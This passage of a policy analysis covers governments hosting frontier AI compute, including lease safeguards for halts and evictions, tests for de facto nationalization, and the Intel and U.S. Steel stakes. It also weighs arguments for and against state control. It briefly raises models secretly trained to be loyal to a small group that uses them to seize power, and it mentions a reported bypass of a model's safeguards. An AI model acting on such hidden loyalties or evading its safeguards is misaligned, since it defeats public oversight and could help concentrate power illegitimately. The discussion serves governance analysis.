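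Notice to Congress lets legislators question a decision but doesn't stop it. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters that left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures. Reporting a halt afterward places almost no burden on the government, while a waiting period before an eviction delays it by however long Congress chooses. The lease should also let the tenant answer Congress directly. Defense Daily reports that President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with the White House on those requests.

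**Published terms.** Publishing leases, as the federal law proposed earlier would require, also lets a developer check whether the host has favored a rival. Publication takes some time before signing but doesn't delay the host in a crisis. The host should also publish every waiver of a breach, with a short reason. That would expose leniency, which the tenant who benefits has no reason to report.

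A lease could name an arbitrator who must rule on a halt within three days, since a court may take longer than the halt itself. Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The court had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even the 17 days Anthropic waited in California is longer than a 14-day halt. If the halt stays in force while the arbitrator decides, the review doesn't delay the host. If the host has to wait for the ruling, the developer gets up to three days to finish the run or move the model.

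A host doesn't need the same safeguards for a short halt as for an eviction. The periods below are suggestions.

| Safeguard | Emergency halt | Eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Listed dangers, or the general ground for up to seven days | Listed breaches only |
| Findings | One page, sent with the notice | Full reasons, with the lesser remedies considered; the tenant has 14 days to reply |
| Decision | Duty officer outside the host agency | Senior official outside the host agency |
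| Congress | Report within seven days | 30 days' notice, running during the review |
| Review | Ruling within three days, with the halt in force | Ruling within 60 days, with the tenant still in place |
| Delay after the findings | Hours | About 75 days |

A developer could use those 75 days to finish a dangerous run, which would defeat the purpose of the eviction. If the host shows that the danger remains, the arbitrator should therefore be able to extend a halt past the 30-day limit suggested earlier, until the eviction case ends.

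## Telling when hosting has become nationalization

Britain's takeover of British Steel can be dated to July 16, 2026, when the state became the owner. A frontier developer on public land could lose control of its business over several years without any change of owner. To notice this, an assessor has to look at who makes the company's decisions.

In a formal nationalization, the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. In a de facto nationalization, the state controls the company's main decisions without formally taking ownership. The clearest American example of this is from September 2008, when the government put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship. Private investors kept their shares, but a federal regulator took over the powers of the boards and shareholders, and from 2013 the Treasury took nearly all the companies' profits.

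The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" can obscure more precise questions about who holds AI models, who can release them and who has the final decision. Seizing a company is the most extreme of a range of controls.

### Four decisions to check

An AI developer's main decisions are what it trains, who may use its models, whom it hires and who gets the profit. The state has final say over a decision if officials can block the company's choice and impose their own, and the company can't refuse and keep operating.

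The power to block a product's release isn't enough to make a government's role nationalization. American drug regulators can keep a medicine off the market, but the manufacturer still chooses which medicines to develop. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator couldn't block a release. Anthropic's proposal would give the state more power than OpenAI's, but developers would still decide what to build.

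| Decision | Ordinary influence | Signs that the state has the last word | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer trains | Officials get notice of large runs, or can halt one over a listed danger | Officials approve every run, choose its purpose or reassign the chips | Access agreement, halt notices, usage logs |
| Who may use the models | A law blocks releases that fail a published test | Officials choose the customers, or make the developer drop its usage limits | Contracts, license conditions, delayed releases |
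| Whom it hires | Staff on classified projects need clearances | Officials pick or remove executives, or can bar most researchers from their jobs | Board appointments, security agreements |
| Who takes the profit | Rent, taxes, a small stake | The state takes most of the profit and covers the losses | Accounts, share register, loan terms |

A reasonable threshold for nationalization is that the state has the final say over both training and use, and the developer can no longer train and release its next leading model without the state's consent. This control also has to last, so a 30-day halt doesn't meet the threshold, but a halt that officials keep renewing might.

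State influence over hiring and profit is supporting evidence of nationalization, because the state can strongly influence both without deciding what the company makes. In November 2026, allegedly under intense White House lobbying, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. Since January, the government has also required a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, which Mint puts at 15% to 20%. Nvidia still designs its own chips, so it doesn't meet the threshold for nationalization.

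Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, draws the line much earlier. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and the allocation of computing power as the beginnings of nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. His list is useful for spotting a trend, but it would also cover farmers who receive subsidies and sell under export controls, so an assessor can't use it to determine whether a particular company has lost control.

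The best single piece of evidence is what happens when the developer refuses a demand. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and lost federal business, but it continued to train and sell new models. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reported in March that at least 100 Anthropic customers had asked to pause or cancel contracts, so refusing was expensive, though still possible.

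### Three hosting arrangements

| Decision | Plain ground lease | Lease with 5% of computing time and a step-in right | State-owned cluster with a single tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer, except on the state's 5% and during a halt | State, if it must approve each run |
| Use | Developer | Developer | Depends on the access agreement |
| Hiring | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless all staff need clearances |
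| Profit | Developer, after rent | Developer, after rent and the state's computing time | Depends on the access fee |
| Has control passed? | No | No | Possibly |

Under a plain ground lease, the state could gain control of the developer only through threats. If it could revoke the lease at will and the developer had nowhere else to train, officials might get their way on model after model without using any written power. An assessor would then learn more from the developer's record of refusing officials' requests than from the lease.

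For the second arrangement, the details of the step-in clause matter most. If the clause allows one 30-day halt for dangers listed in the lease, the state can delay a model but can't decide what the developer trains next. If officials could declare the emergency themselves and keep the chips until they declared it over, they would have final authority over training for as long as they liked. A claim on computing time that grows with the state's needs could have the same effect more slowly.

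A state-owned cluster gives the state control over a developer only if the developer depends on it. If the developer has sold its other chips, a hosting agreement that lets officials approve each training run and each release would amount to nationalization.

Los Alamos National Laboratory shows what nationalization through hosting might look like. The government owns the site and equipment and sets the mission, while a private consortium employs the staff and earns a fee. The government did not have to seize the consortium, which exists to run the laboratory and so has no separate business to return to if the two disagree.

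### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, under an agreement with the Commerce Department that Intel disclosed in a securities filing (Intel, 2025). The government paid with $8.9 billion that Intel had already won in grants and a defense award. According to Intel, the stake is passive. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and with limited exceptions it votes as the board recommends.

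The agreement gives the government one way to influence Intel's strategy. For five years, if Intel's ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips, falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of the shares at $20 each, or about $4.5 billion in total. According to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, the government's original stake was worth about $50 billion by June 2026, which would put a further 5% at about $25 billion. If Intel had sold control of the foundry at that share price, the government could have gained roughly $20 billion at the other shareholders' expense. The clause has therefore become a stronger deterrent to such a sale as the share price has risen.

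U.S. Steel gave the government more power over its decisions, though the government invested nothing. In June 2025 President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company for nearly $15 billion on condition that the government received a "golden share", which carries veto rights. According to Cravath, a law firm, the share has no economic value and the government can't sell or transfer it. Fortune (2025) reports that the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close factories. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* also lists cuts to the promised investment among the decisions that need consent.

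The share also lets the government appoint one director. According to S&P Global, consent must come from Trump or someone he designates while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. In a November 2025 letter published in the Federal Register, Trump designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce undersecretary, and used his right to appoint the director.

| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
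|---|---|---|
| What the government provided | $8.9 billion | Permission for the takeover |
| Share of profits | 9.9% of any dividends | None |
| Directors | None | One |
| Vetoes | None, but it can buy more shares if Intel sells control of the foundry | Headquarters, name, moving jobs abroad, closing plants, cutting investment |
| Last word on products, customers or most hiring | No | No |

Neither deal meets the threshold, but the golden share comes closer, because the government can force a company to continue an activity by vetoing a decision to stop it. In September 2025 U.S. Steel reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois after the administration objected. A similar veto over an AI developer might cover withdrawing a model from government use. The government could then prevent the developer from refusing new terms and leaving, as Anthropic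 offered to do in its dispute with the Pentagon.

A stake like the one in Intel would be much less intrusive. Kalash suggests small, non-voting stakes in AI companies that benefit from public computing power, energy support or government contracts, with the returns going into a public fund. A government that hosts a developer's compute could ask for such a stake as rent. It would share in the developer's profits without gaining a say in what the developer trains, though officials might be slower to halt the runs of a company the government partly owns.

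### Adding up separate measures

Hosting could become nationalization without anyone deciding to nationalize. Suppose a developer moves into a federal campus in 2027 because power is available there two years sooner than at a private site. In 2028 it takes a federal loan for chips and gives the government 10% of its shares. In 2029 officials use an emergency power to delay one of its models, and the developer agrees to get their approval for all later releases to avoid another delay. In 2030 it signs an exclusive contract for classified work that lets officials set the training schedule on the campus and requires most of its researchers to hold security clearances. In 2031 it closes its last private site to save money.

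Several agencies made these decisions, each for a sensible reason. By 2030 officials had final authority over releases and most of the training, and could keep a researcher out by denying a clearance. But control passed to them only in 2031, when the developer chose to close the last site where it could train without the officials' consent.

A Cairo Review article predicts something similar in the United States, in three stages. The government first gets information through reporting and testing. It then requires its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it builds developers into its own operations through classified projects, defense contracts and priority access to chips and power. The article predicts outright nationalization only if those steps fail or a crisis intervenes, and says ad hoc responses to crises may drive the process more than legislation does.

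In 2026, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but it gave no public evidence. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising the decision. During the restriction, the government had the final say over who could use a model that Anthropic considered ready for release.

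The newest official measure is milder. On December 3, 2026, the White House met the six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027. The companies' own boards will review compliance, so the accord gives officials information and some influence. An assessor should reassess this if officials begin choosing the auditors or committee members.

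Someone has to keep track of all the government's ties to a developer. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, counted federal stakes in 41 companies, and that it is unclear how the government will track them. A hosting agency could publish a yearly list of every federal lease, loan, stake, emergency order and exclusive contract involving its tenant. Without such a list, an agency might add a condition without realizing that, combined with the existing ones, it amounts to nationalization.

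### How the process stalls or reverses

Proposals for state ownership of AI companies have so far produced more discussion than deals. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a public fund to hold 50% of the big AI companies, and President Trump promised to look into a "partnership with the American public", according to Dolan. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's Sam Altman was proposing that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American public funds. In October, TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about a government stake.

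Disagreement inside the government can stop a plan too. In late November, Trump considered a stake in Nvidia but worried about insider-trading claims, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the company didn't need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Elections also matter. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that he expects the Democratic Congress to examine the government's stakes in 2027, and noted that the administration had bought them without congressional approval.

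Even majority ownership can be temporary. The Treasury took about 61% of General Motors in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in conservatorship in 2025, 17 years after officials had presented it as temporary. The Treasury could leave General Motors by selling shares to willing buyers, while leaving the mortgage companies required deciding who would bear the risk of millions of home loans.

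A state host would find some kinds of control easier to give up than others. It can sell shares in weeks and let an exclusive contract expire. It can delete any copy it holds of the developer's weights, but the developer cannot be sure that no other copy exists. A developer that no longer has a private site might need years to build one. A host that wants its control to be reversible should therefore avoid collecting weights and let the developer keep enough capacity elsewhere to train its next model.

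### The case for tighter state control

#### Protecting the weights

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that private companies couldn't protect the most powerful models from Chinese spies, and that the US government would end up running the work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. Forethought agrees that a single project could probably use the government's best security and would have fewer systems to defend, but expects it to attract more serious and earlier attacks.

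Forethought adds that the government could instead provide strong security to several private projects, or require them to have it. A government that hosts the compute can do either through a lease, so the need for security is a better reason for strict lease terms on guards and server halls than for taking over the developer.

#### Stopping dangerous work

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction, want governments to be able to halt frontier development altogether. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures. They say a US national project would make it possible to apply safeguards centrally and would limit the spread of dangerous models. They still reject it, based on ratings that are judgments rather than measurements.

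| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project does better than light regulation only in limiting misuse. Barnett and Scher expect such a project to race for global dominance, and a government in a race has little reason to use its power to stop. Their argument for a halt is therefore an argument for an international agreement, which control of data centers would help enforce.

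#### Less racing

Companies that fear losing to a rival may cut corners on safety. Merging them into a single project could reduce that pressure, since the project would have no Western rival. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow the race and competing companies sometimes try to outdo each other on safety. China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work.

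A host that gained control of one tenant would get even less of this benefit. If the state took over the developer at Portsmouth and slowed its training, developers on private land would keep racing.

#### Public accountability and profit

Others object to private owners making these decisions at all. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that society can't leave it to oligarchs. Sanders wants the public to have a role in the technology's future and the workers it affects to share in the profits. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman has mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

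The argument for state ownership is strongest when a developer's decisions could endanger people who never agreed to the risk. But state ownership makes those decisions accountable to the public only if the public can see them and vote on them. A secret project under one president might be less accountable than a private company that has to obey published laws.

### The case against

#### Concentrated power

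Forethought's best guess is that merging Western AI projects would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain and describes its work as a rough research note. It argues that a single project would have no Western competitor with similar models and would work more closely with the White House than several projects could. A small group inside the project might then be able to use its AI to seize power, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had trained the models to be secretly loyal to that group.

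Supporters can answer that a well-designed project would have checks, such as letting private companies sell access to its models. Forethought replies that these checks would only be policies, which the project could ignore once it became powerful enough, whereas competitors would limit it whether or not it agreed. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later studied a project shared among several governments, but Forethought doesn't plan to pursue most of that work further.

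A state that controlled only one of several developers would concentrate less power, because the others could still compete. But its officials would have a new reason to favor that developer. DeHaven compares a government that owns stakes to a referee with a personal interest in one of the teams. The president's investments can worsen this conflict of interest. CBS News reports that Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

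#### Lost competition

Competition gives companies a reason to sell better models to more people at lower prices, and Forethought expects a single project to offer the rest of the world less access. State control could also slow AI development. The Cairo Review argues that China has far more power over its companies than Washington does, yet steers its AI developers instead of seizing them, partly because a state laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind. The Review also warns that foreign customers may switch to open Chinese models if they think Washington can cut off American ones without warning.

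A government that wants to slow dangerous work might welcome slower progress, but it would benefit only if the researchers who left didn't continue the same work for a rival or in another country.

#### Secrecy and less outside scrutiny

Forethought notes that rival developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's mistakes. Combining them into a single project would remove that check. Classification would make outside checks even harder, since journalists and independent researchers can't examine a model they aren't allowed to know about. Even the national security agreement behind the government's golden share in a steel company isn't public, according to Weil.

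Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing the details of a dangerous model could help people misuse it. A state that controls a developer could give full access to cleared evaluators from outside the host agency and require them to report to Congress. There would still be fewer of them than there are researchers who test a commercial model after its release, and they could lose their access if officials disliked their findings.
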